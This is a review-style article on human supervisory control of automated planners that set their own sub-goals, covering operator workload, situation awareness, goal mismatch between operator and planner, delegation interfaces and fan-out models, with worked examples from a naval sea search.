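# Operator attention and workload when automation sets its own intermediate goals

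## Specifying a mission first and supervising it afterwards

In supervisory control, a person instructs an automated system, monitors it as it does the work, and intervenes when needed. Power stations, airliners, spacecraft and teams of uncrewed vehicles all run this way to some degree. Programming increasingly does too, through AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and take many steps towards a user's goal with little human input. In the newer systems, the operator often writes a pre-mission specification (the goals, constraints, priorities and permissions set before work starts) instead of listing the steps, and the system sets its own intermediate goals, or sub-goals. This relieves the operator of some work, but it also changes what the operator has to watch and understand.

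An operator might instruct planning software to have a team of uncrewed vehicles search a stretch of coastal sea, find the targets, avoid detection and return with fuel to spare. The software then works out which vehicle searches where, and in what order. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) describes the US Navy programme on which this example is based. The programme's missions had three conflicting purposes, because gathering intelligence draws the vehicles towards threats and sensors, while secrecy and the vehicles' safety require keeping away from them. In such a system, the human states the goals and constraints, then reviews the plan and approves or overrides it. Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, at the German Aerospace Center, divide the work in much the same way for a future fighter cockpit from which the crew manages several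 drones.

### Direct control, scripts and stated goals

The operator could run the search under direct control, steering each vehicle or ordering every leg of its route. The operator then knows the next step because they choose it, but the vehicles get little done while the operator is busy elsewhere. A script frees some of the operator's attention because the vehicles carry out steps the operator wrote beforehand (vehicle A sweeps the northern lane at 14:00, then turns south). The operator still knows what comes next, but vehicle A will sweep the northern lane even if a patrol boat has entered it.

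When given a goal, the software replans. Vehicle A breaks off, vehicle B takes over the rest of the lane, and vehicle C drops its last area to save fuel. No person chose these steps, and the operator could not have listed them that morning.

The European standard for operating spacecraft has nearly the same divisions. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems*, a background page from a technology company, lists the standard's four levels: real-time control from the ground (E1), stored commands that run at set times (E2), on-board procedures that events trigger (E3), and goal-oriented replanning on board (E4). E3 is the borderline case. The ground team may not know which procedure will run next, but people wrote all the procedures and the team can look them up, whereas no complete list exists at E4.

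In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) distinguished a computer that only expands the supervisor's commands into detailed actions from one that acts on new information under a blanket authorisation. They pointed out that the supervisor sees and acts through the computer in both cases, and so may not know which of the two the computer is doing.

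### What becomes of the supervisor's five roles

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired that workshop, divided the supervisor's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes them in that order. The supervisor plans before switching the automation on, instructs the computer, checks that the work is going to plan, steps in when it is not, and uses the outcome to plan better next time. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat within short intervals, while lessons feed back into planning only over long ones.

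The operator's planning work shrinks most, because goal-driven software takes over setting sub-goals, which Sheridan and Hennessy include in planning. The operator still decides what counts as success, what is forbidden, and which goal gives way when two conflict. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, since the human must be able to set sub-goals. That can remain true of the sea search, where the operator may still order vehicle B into the eastern bay first, but such an order is now an exception and interrupts a plan already under way.

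Teaching the automation takes fewer instructions, but they are harder to write. The operator might replace thirty waypoints with three sentences, which have to work in situations nobody has foreseen. Chen and colleagues note that complex tasks need more planning and teaching, and that how much the supervisor has to monitor and intervene afterwards depends on how well they did both. An operator who never specifies how much fuel counts as "to spare" will have to decide during the mission.

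Monitoring takes more work when the operator gives vehicles a goal instead of a script, because the operator can no longer just compare each vehicle's position with a list and has to work out where it is going, why, and whether that still serves the mission. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan treats diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. That distinction is useful here because an odd-looking turn may be a fault or a good decision.

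Operators should intervene less often, but each intervention should take more effort because they have to understand the current plan before changing it. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that an operator who cannot find the basis for a computer's answer tends either to look for reasons to reject it or to hand over the decision. Operators should also learn more, though more about how the planner behaves and less about how to plan a search. These changes are inferred from job descriptions, and experiments are needed to determine how large they are.

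### Where goal-setting passes to the machine

Scales of autonomy are meant to measure how far control has passed from the operator to the computer. The best known is the ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion once the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the operator. The scale grades who takes a decision but does not measure how much that decision contains. An operator who approves a single search plan at level 5 may be approving thirty sub-goals.

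*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) presents a newer scale that is more useful on this point. The scale grades spacecraft from 0 to 5 by what the craft does and what people on the ground still have to do.

| Level | On board | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyses the situation and commands everything else |
| 1 | Reports its own assessment of the situation | Checks that assessment and commands everything |
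| 2 | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Evaluates the remedies and starts any action |
| 3 | Acts on faults and risks; proposes mission plans | Approves mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and executes mission plans; helps to set mission parameters | Monitors on a regular schedule |
| 5 | Sets the mission parameters as well | Looks in occasionally; gets reports on request |

The spacecraft takes over setting sub-goals first, then goals. At level 3 it proposes sub-goals and waits for approval, and at level 4 it acts on them. Control of the goals themselves starts to shift at level 4, where people and the spacecraft work out mission parameters together, and at level 5 the spacecraft sets the goals. The sea search is at level 3 if the operator must approve the plan, and close to level 4 if the vehicles set off at once. Communication between spacecraft and ground also moves from detailed commands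 and nearly raw data to tasks, goals and eventually strategy, and from level 3 upwards the spacecraft increasingly drives it.

Baker and Phillips intended the scale for lawmakers, officials and the public, and it does not show how hard the operator's job is. Their companion paper, *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), leaves the complexity of the task and its surroundings for future work. A search of empty ocean and a search of a crowded strait can therefore both be rated level 4.

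The level 5 arrangement, with reports on request, also fits poorly with current European practice. ECSS (2025), the latest revision of the European operability standard, requires a spacecraft to report every operationally significant action its on-board autonomy takes, meaning any action that changes the on-board configuration or calls for intervention from the ground. Choosing what to observe next need not do either, so a spacecraft could follow the standard and still change its sub-goals without a report.

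### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In the sea search, the operator perceives that vehicle B has turned east, comprehends that it turned because a patrol boat has blocked vehicle A's lane, and projects that B will run short of fuel before reaching its last area.

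A script gives the operator much of the projection, because it lists the next step. With only a stated goal, the operator has no such list, so one would expect projection to suffer first. An experiment by Cummings and Mitchell (2006), which Chen and colleagues review, is consistent with this. Operators supervised four uncrewed aircraft at several levels of automation. Their perception and comprehension were best when the automation acted unless they vetoed it in time, but their projection was not best at that level. They also destroyed more targets in error at that level than with less automation.

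Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. More automation does not reliably lower it. Ruff and colleagues compared automation that waits for consent with automation that goes ahead unless overruled. In their 2002 study, with aids that were right 95% of the time, waiting for consent produced the higher workload because operators double-checked the proposals, but it also gave them the best situation awareness. Their 2004 study found the opposite pattern for workload. Automation that went ahead unless overruled became more demanding as time pressure rose, while the workload of giving consent stayed level. Checking a proposal and stopping one in time both take effort, and which takes more seems to depend on the pace of the mission.

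### Bainbridge's argument

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that leaves a person monitoring automation slow or unable to take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why this happens. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators with the rest, typically monitoring and emergency takeover.

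Bainbridge first argues that physical skills decay without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert operator may no longer be one after months of monitoring. When such an operator takes over, they may overcorrect and then have to correct the corrections. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does. Their knowledge of the process suffers too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they build such knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

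The operator also needs a picture of the plant's present state. This picture consists more of predictions and decisions the operator has already made than of raw readings, and it takes time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to form this picture.

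The monitoring left to the operator is hard to sustain. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A plant cannot solve this problem by hiring unskilled monitors because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains in its reading of Bainbridge, they would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

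The last step in Bainbridge's argument matters most for systems that set their own sub-goals. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no sound basis for judging them, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

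These problems don't all apply equally to the sea search. The half-hour limit on attention may matter less than in a quiet control room, because vehicles that keep changing their plans give the operator plenty to look at. The operator's lack of a clear picture of the system and inability to check its decisions matter more. A chemical batch has a known correct course over time, which special training or displays can show to the operator, whereas the search has only plans that serve the goals more or less well.

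### What the measures catch and miss

The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people usually fill in after a task. They rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the score is a weighted average of these ratings. The questionnaire is cheap and does not interrupt the work, but it gives only one score for the whole mission. Supervision tends to consist of long quiet stretches and sudden peaks, so an operator who was overwhelmed for two minutes can still have a moderate score.

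The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to interrupt the task and question the operator. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions such as where vehicle B is and where it will go next. Comparing the answers with the simulator's record shows what the operator knew. But freezing the simulation disrupts the task and works poorly in short trials, and the method cannot be used in a real mission. Stated goals add another difficulty, because a question about the next step has a definite answer only if the software does not replan after the freeze.

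The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves afterwards. In the ten-item version that Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used, three items cover the demands of the situation (D), four the attention the person could supply (S) and three the person's understanding of it (U). With each letter standing for the sum of its items, the overall score is

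SA = U + S − D

The problem is that D (demand) and S (supply) measure attention and so overlap with workload. In the experiment, eighteen people used screens, a vibrating vest or both to watch for vehicles converging on a simulated self-driving car or drone. With screens alone, the mean score was 5.3 points lower for the drone (15.98) than for the car (21.28). Most of this apparent loss of awareness reflected a harder task. On average, higher demand lowered the score by about 5.6 points and poorer understanding by only about 2.1, while an increase in supplied attention raised it by 2.4.

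Ratings of demand also correlated with NASA-TLX scores in all six conditions, at 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues cite a supporting factor analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators, in which demand and supply grouped with the mental-demand, time-pressure and effort scales of NASA-TLX but understanding did not. They therefore analyse the three parts separately. Even on the understanding items, people report only what they believe they understand. An earlier comparison of the two techniques found that SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, whereas SART followed their confidence more closely, so an operator who is sure but wrong about vehicle B's next move can score well on SART.

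Researchers can measure utilisation without questioning the operator. It is the share of mission time the operator spends on countable tasks, such as approving a plan or answering an alert, so twelve busy minutes in an hour make 20%. It helps in estimating how many vehicles one person could handle (the fan-out), but it usually leaves out passive watching. That is a serious gap for supervisors, who take few visible actions and whose most important decision in an hour may be to leave things alone. In the example above, utilisation is 20% whether the operator spends the other 48 minutes working out why a vehicle turned east or not watching at all. Handing sub-goals to software widens the gap, because it leaves the operator with fewer countable tasks and more watching.

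## How the operator's goals and the planner's goals come apart

An operator and a planner can disagree about whether a mission is going well even when the planner has followed every instruction. Linegang and colleagues explain this with a model from control theory, in which a system compares a target with a measured result and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18 has an error of two degrees and keeps the heating on until the error is gone. In goal-driven planning, the operator and the planner measure error against different targets.

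The model came from problems in the Navy programme behind the sea-search example. According to Steinberg of the Naval Air Warfare Center, that programme aimed to manage five to ten vehicles of several types from one control station. Naval experts struggled to specify a mission's parameters in the form the planning software required and to understand how and why it arrived at its plans. They also sometimes questioned what the vehicles did. Linegang and colleagues give no figures for how often these problems occurred, and the Navy evaluation that Steinberg mentions had only seven operators.

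### Explicit, implicit and pre-programmed goals

The operator first states explicit goals, such as identifying the threats in a region. The operator usually also has implicit, unstated goals, such as not alerting the enemy. The planner has pre-programmed goals from its developers, such as using little fuel. It makes a plan that serves the explicit and pre-programmed goals and carries it out unless the operator intervenes.

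From then on, the operator judges events against the explicit and implicit goals, while the planner measures them against the explicit and pre-programmed ones. A step that reduces the error the planner measures may increase the error the operator sees, so Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow as the plan proceeds.

The operator's implicit goals and the planner's pre-programmed goals sometimes coincide. On a long patrol, for example, the operator may care about fuel as much as the planner's developers did. An operator could therefore work with a planner for weeks before noticing on a mission that their goals differ.

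### Two routes, scored twice

Suppose the operator of the sea search tells the planner only to find the targets, and takes for granted that the vehicles should stay hidden. The planner is also built to save fuel. Vehicle B can search the next stretch by an inshore route that passes a coastal radar or by a longer offshore route. The numbers below are invented ratings of each route from 0 to 10, and each score is one rating minus another.

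| Route | Information gained | Detection risk | Fuel used | Operator's score (information − risk) | Planner's score (information − fuel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inshore | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Offshore | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The operator expects vehicle B to go offshore, but it turns towards the radar. By the operator's estimate, the turn adds one point of information and five points of risk, so the operator could reasonably suspect a navigation fault. The planner detects no error because the inshore route scores highest under its own scoring system.

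If the mission has four such stretches and the planner goes inshore each time, the operator's shortfall grows by 4 points on each, reaching 16, while the planner's stays at zero. Ordering vehicle B offshore makes the planner record a loss of 3 points and, if it is free to replan, it turns inshore again on the next stretch. The operator may well mistake this for a second fault.

The obvious remedy is to state the missing goal, but the planner needs it as a number. Let *w* be the weight the operator gives to detection risk, with information and fuel each weighted at 1. The planner's scores become

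inshore: 8 − 2 − 6*w* = 6 − 6*w*

offshore: 7 − 4 − *w* = 3 − *w*

The planner chooses the offshore route only if *w* is above 0.6. An operator who enters 0.5 has stated the goal but still gets the inshore route, by 3 points to 2.5. A naval officer can easily order a crew to stay hidden, but may not know how much fuel one point of detection risk is worth. This would explain at least some of the experts' trouble with parameters.

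The right weight can also change during the mission. Linegang and colleagues describe an operator who at first wants the vehicles to avoid both detection and physical threats, but later accepts detection much more readily than the loss of a vehicle. A planner may not make that distinction. If the enemy has spotted the vehicles, the operator may prefer the inshore route for its extra information, but a planner with *w* still set to 1 keeps them offshore, which the operator may find too cautious.

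### Being surprised and disagreeing

Research on robot planning has a formal version of the same problem. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, consider a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside whose map is out of date. The robot has a model of its task, covering its beliefs, its goals and the actions open to it, and the commander has a picture of that model. The robot's plan is inexplicable if

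cost of the robot's best plan > cost of the plan the commander expects

with both costs calculated in the commander's picture. The robot can then conform, by choosing a plan closer to the expected one even if it is worse by the robot's own model. Alternatively, it can keep its plan and correct the commander's picture until the plan looks best there too, which is what model reconciliation means.

This formulation separates surprise at a plan from disagreement with it, which the Navy model does not. Linegang and colleagues compare the planner's goals with what the operator wants, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues compare the robot's model with what the human believes it to be. Explaining that the planner saves fuel and ignores radar can keep an operator from mistaking the inshore turn for a fault, but the operator may still object to the turn.

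A short explanation may also leave the operator unable to predict the planner's next decision. Suppose the operator assumes that they both score routes by information minus risk. Learning that the planner ignores detection is enough to make the inshore route look best, by 8 points to 7, so the smallest sufficient explanation leaves out fuel. The operator will then be surprised again when two routes offer equal information and the planner picks the one that uses less fuel. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise a related problem, that the smallest explanation of one plan can invalidate the explanation of an earlier plan. But explaining every difference between the models takes longer and may obscure the important ones.

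They also tested how people themselves explain plans. Students played the robot and marked changes on a teammate's faulty map to show that a given route was correct and the best available. Most explanations from the 12 students with no limit on detail listed every difference between the two maps. The 10 students asked to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of differences that was sufficient. Both groups were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were enough. The maps differed only in where rubble lay, so the result is weak evidence of how people would explain a difference in goals, which a survey of the building would not reveal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that the theory treats the human as a perfectly rational decision-maker.

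### Displays built on the goal model

Linegang and colleagues argued against the common advice to design displays around what experts call relevant. Such a display would cover the explicit goals and perhaps some implicit ones, but it would give even less prominence to the pre-programmed goals, which the operator already tends to overlook, and so make the mismatch worse. They proposed organising the display around everything in the mission environment that affects the plan, whether or not experts normally attend to it.

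Their prototype, Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems (MiDAS), draws a blue boundary on the map where the enemy could detect a vehicle and a red one where the vehicle could come to harm. The operator can break the red boundary down into enemy weapons, bad weather and the limits of each vehicle's range. In the route example, the operator would see the radar's reach and vehicle B's range margin, and could at least suspect that fuel explained the turn, but the map would not show how heavily the planner weighted fuel.

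Several groups of naval experts commented on the designs, and their feedback was sometimes contradictory. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive, while those who knew it less well also objected to some of the basic ideas, such as grouping information they were used to seeing separately. Linegang and colleagues read this as consistent with their model, which predicts harsh criticism of features tied to pre-programmed goals. But if both praise and criticism fit the model, expert opinion cannot be used to test it. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, also distrusted experts' intuitions about displays, and instead asked them what they expected of future automation.

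Linegang and colleagues report no controlled comparison of whether operators make fewer mistaken interventions with the new displays. The project's proposal, Navy STTR's *Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems (MiDAS)* (2005), planned to evaluate the prototype in a simulation in its second phase. According to Hydro International's *US Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Contracts*, Aptima, the company behind the project, later built on the displays in a system for coordinating large numbers of vehicles. This shows continued interest in the idea, but it is weaker evidence than a measured benefit would be.

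### Delegation and the Playbook

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman started from how people successfully delegate work to one another. Delegation means giving a subordinate a task and some authority over how to do it. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), they argue that this requires the supervisor and subordinate to share a hierarchy of tasks. For example, "search the bay" contains "fly to the bay", which contains a series of waypoints, and the supervisor can give orders at whichever level suits the moment.

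*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes how much a supervisor has delegated in terms of abstraction, resources and authority. Asking an assistant to "get me to LAX on Monday" is more abstract than naming the booking site and asking for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. A spending limit of $5,000 delegates more resources than one of $100. Authority runs from none to full, much as on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. It can differ between decisions within one mission. For example, a drone may choose its own route but need approval to take off.

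Playbook, the software that grew out of this theory, borrows from team sports the idea of calling a complicated move by a short name. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator selects a play such as "Airfield Denial" and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The play is already defined as flying in, attacking and flying out, and the planner works out the rest or reports that no feasible plan exists. A complete plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. An operator who cares about a detail, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation, can open that part of the hierarchy and set it.

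Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which the sea search can illustrate.

| Instruction | Example | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Locate every vessel in the bay | Achieve it by any available means |
| Plan | Sweep the northern lane, then the bay | Follow it, whatever the outcome |
| Prohibition | Stay out of the radar's range | Avoid the forbidden state or action |
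| Required step | Pass the headland on the way | Include it in the plan |
| Policy | Staying hidden matters more than saving fuel | Choose the most valuable option |

For the first four, the planner must also report when it cannot comply. Either the prohibition or the policy in the table could have kept vehicle B offshore. The prohibition is easier to write, but it would still apply when a brief pass through the radar's range was the only way to find the last target. A policy can handle that case if the operator has set the values well. Miller recommends policies when a supervisor must give orders long in advance, for circumstances nobody can foresee. In a separate system for allocating battlefield communications, commanders could give weather data an importance of 0.2 in general and 0.8 when a reconnaissance unit needed it.

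The early Playbook prototypes accepted only plans and required steps, and Miller expected that supporting goals and prohibitions would require further changes to the software. The early system therefore fits the theory's claims about named plans better than its claims about goals alone.

The theory's central claim about workload is that the more authority the supervisor hands over, the less work the supervisor has left. Miller had no rigorous tests of this at the time, though experiments with Playbook-like interfaces, including one based on a robot game called RoboFlag, were under way. Miller conceded that delegating to a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

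### Why authority saves work only when the goals match

*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) explains where the mismatch can come from. An order that covered every contingency would be a computer program and would save the supervisor no work, so Miller argues that every order relies on a "backplane" of shared, unstated rules, priorities and expectations. For example, a football captain doesn't have to tell the players to leave their guns at home. Machines have only fragments of such a backplane, such as an alert when fuel reaches the minimum needed to return. Miller warns that explicit orders and background assumptions can combine to produce unexpected results.

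This is close to the Navy model, though the terms differ. The planner and the operator share a background to the extent that the planner's pre-programmed goals match the operator's implicit ones. In the route example they do not match, and the planner's level of authority determines how much harm the mismatch does before the operator can correct it. If the planner needs approval, the operator can reject the inshore route before the mission starts, but must check the whole plan to do so. If the planner may act until overruled, the operator can step in after the first stretch, when the shortfall is 4 points. If the planner only reports afterwards, the operator learns of the full 16-point shortfall too late to correct it.

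If the planner's goals matched the operator's, the shortfall would be zero in all three cases and the checking would have been wasted effort. Delegation therefore saves work only to the extent that the specification and the planner's built-in goals together capture what the operator wants.

Miller is encouraged by the long record of delegation between people, especially in war. Yet Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, found that trained officers often fail to convey what they want. Four US Army battalion commanders each had a week to write orders, including a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The battalion and company commanders then received reports that the enemy had blocked a company's mission or that the company had finished it easily, and each said what the company should do next. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses as matching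 their intent, but three of those matched only by coincidence and three were substantially different. That leaves 11 of the 32, or 34%.

Shattuck chose situations that the original orders did not cover, so the figure doesn't apply to routine orders, but these are the situations in which a planner has to set new sub-goals. Although the officers shared training and doctrine, some disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay". Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander did no better. Successful company commanders consulted the statement of intent, while unsuccessful ones generally did not.

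Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) report in *How a machine can understand the command intent* that people still had to program a commander's intent into the machine by hand, which took valuable time. A fair estimate of the work that delegation saves has to subtract the work of writing the specification and repairing its gaps.

### What each account predicts for monitoring

In delegation theory, supervisors use the order they gave to decide what to watch. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates by reviewing their plans, receiving periodic updates and accepting interruptions only for significant deviations. In *Delegation and transparency* (2014), he adds that people can save mental effort only if they don't have to know everything the automation is doing and why. Monitoring should therefore shrink as the automation gains authority, until it consists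 mainly of dealing with exceptions. The software lagged behind this idea. Navy STTR's *Plan Understanding & Mission Assessment (PUMA)* (2005), a proposal from Miller's company under the same funding topic as MiDAS, described Playbook as having sophisticated planning but "minimal capabilities for execution monitoring and intervention".

The Navy model implies that exception alerts will miss an important class of problems. Vehicle B's inshore turn triggers no alert because it breaks no order. The operator either notices the turn and suspects a fault, or learns about it when the enemy reacts. To avoid both outcomes, the operator has to track whatever drives the planner's choices, including factors that seemed irrelevant when the mission began. How much monitoring this takes depends on how far the planner's goals differ from the operator's and how long the plan has been running, as well as on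 the planner's authority.

An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by holding authority constant and varying only whether the planner's built-in goals match what operators leave unsaid. If the Navy model is right, operators with a mismatched planner should question and override it more often as the mission goes on, even with reliable alerts for every broken instruction. The simple version of delegation theory predicts little difference between the groups, because both planners follow instructions equally well. Miller's later account includes unstated background, so it makes the same prediction as the Navy model.

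The choice affects what designers put on the screen. Cook and Smallman expect supervisors to move from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring mission-level goals, tasks and status. If that status covers only the operator's stated goals, it will show vehicle B's inshore run as a success, because the run gathered more information than the offshore route would have.

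## Models of how much attention each system needs

One person can supervise several vehicles only if each vehicle can work alone for a while. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used these two durations to derive the fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once.

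### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since the operator last attended to it. Effectiveness falls over time, and neglect time is how long it takes to reach a chosen minimum. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time until the next turn or obstacle, so denser obstacles make it shorter.

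Each vehicle goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and takes up the operator for IT of it. The fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles that fit into one cycle:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a vehicle runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. While the first vehicle runs, the operator has just enough time to help ten others.

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring a robot's current effectiveness by how fast it approaches its target, but note that a robot can approach quickly while driving into a dead end. In their experiments, people often saw such problems and stepped in before the robot detected them. In the sea search, the planner's score always ranks the inshore route best, so by that score vehicle B's neglect time lasts the whole mission. By the operator's score, it ends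 at the first turn towards the radar. A neglect time measured against the planner's own goals will therefore be too long wherever those goals differ from the operator's.

### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list three unrealistic assumptions behind the original formula. Vehicles never need help at the same moment, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped these assumptions by adding waiting time (WT) to the formula:

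FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT = total queue waits + total lost-awareness waits

A vehicle that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle (a queue wait) or has not realised that help is needed (a lost-awareness wait). The vehicle also waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do, and Cummings and Mitchell count this wait as part of interaction time (IT).

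Suppose each vehicle in the example waits half a minute in the queue and another minute because the operator has not noticed the problem. The fan-out falls from 11 to 10/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5, although the vehicles are as capable as before.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation in which twelve people each supervised four combat aircraft, with one of four levels of schedule support. Interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds and lost-awareness waits 263.7 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of support. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it in time. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) inferred that the number of vehicles one person can supervise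 will have a clear upper limit, because lost-awareness waits are hard to eliminate.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, since only three people used each level of support and the waits varied widely. The experimenters also inferred lost awareness from mouse clicks and time stamps, recording it whenever a vehicle had a problem and the operator was inactive. Some cases were clear, as when people forgot to fire on a target and left an aircraft circling. But an operator who had seen the problem and was silently working out its cause would have looked the same in the log. This matters more with a planner that sets its own sub-goals, because the operator has more to work out before clicking on anything.

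### Why a longer neglect time may not help

Vehicles that replan for themselves should have a longer neglect time than scripted ones, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that this need not reduce the attention they need. They imagine a robot that takes instructions written in formal logic and reasons for itself. It could run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions might take the operator more effort than the robot saved.

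Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning a solution and expressing that solution as commands. Stating a goal can simplify the commands, but without a script to consult, the operator may need longer to understand what a vehicle has done since the last interaction. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were.

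The revised formula shows how much this could matter. All the times below are invented, in minutes.

| Arrangement | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Goal, operator keeps track easily | 30 | 1 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Goal, operator needs longer to catch up | 30 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Goal, operator has lost track | 30 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Tripling the neglect time raises the fan-out only if the sum of interaction time and wait time (IT + WT) grows by less than a factor of three. The formula cannot predict whether it will, so the net effect of delegating goals has to be measured in experiments. Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate the time people needed to reorient themselves, because their software tracked the cursor and not when someone understood the situation.

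Olsen and Goodrich found that people who doubted a robot's intelligence intervened sooner, which shortened its neglect time in practice. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between belief and ability grows. In a study of the new model, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out.

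In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) reports three experiments with a model of the same kind. The number of robots a person could handle depended on how well the person's pattern of attention matched the robots' ability, not just on the robots' autonomy. Commanding robots in groups made large teams possible but left the operator less able to observe or direct any one robot. These results suggest that in goal-driven systems, a planner's extra ability is partly wasted until the operator learns when to leave it alone.

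### The operator as a queue with one server

Queueing models treat the operator as a single server who helps one vehicle at a time. They use the average rate at which vehicles need help and the average rate at which the operator deals with them. Nehme and Cummings justify the single-server assumption by arguing that people can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at a time.

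A standard queueing calculation shows what happens to the original example when requests no longer arrive at neat intervals. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary at random (exponentially, in the textbook version) around averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute. The operator notices every request at once and takes them in order. For *N* vehicles,

share of time busy = 1 − 1/*S*(*N*), where *S*(0) = 1 and *S*(*N*) = 1 + *N* × (IT/NT) × *S*(*N* − 1)

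average queue wait = *N* × IT / (share of time busy) − NT − IT

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average queue wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.5 min |
| 8 | 66% | 1.1 min |
| 9 | 73% | 1.4 min |
| 11 | 84% | 2.1 min |

Under the original formula, an operator with eleven vehicles is always busy and no vehicle waits. In the queueing model, requests bunch together, so the operator is idle 16% of the time, yet the average wait for help is twice as long as the average interaction. The average wait exceeds the average interaction from eight vehicles upwards.

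The calculation also shows that the revised fan-out formula is circular, because the queue waits it uses grow with the number of vehicles it is supposed to predict. The formula gives a fan-out of about 8 with the five-vehicle wait and about 4 with the eleven-vehicle wait. Cummings and Mitchell took their waits from teams of four. They describe the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction, which is the safer reading.

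The order in which the operator helps vehicles also matters, especially when the vehicles or their tasks differ. Nehme and Cummings contrast handling requests in the order they arrive with handling the most important task first. They also note that some operators create work for themselves, for example by planning a route by hand when an automated planner is available. In their simulation, the effect of switching from identical vehicles to a mixed team depended heavily on how the change affected the operator's utilisation.

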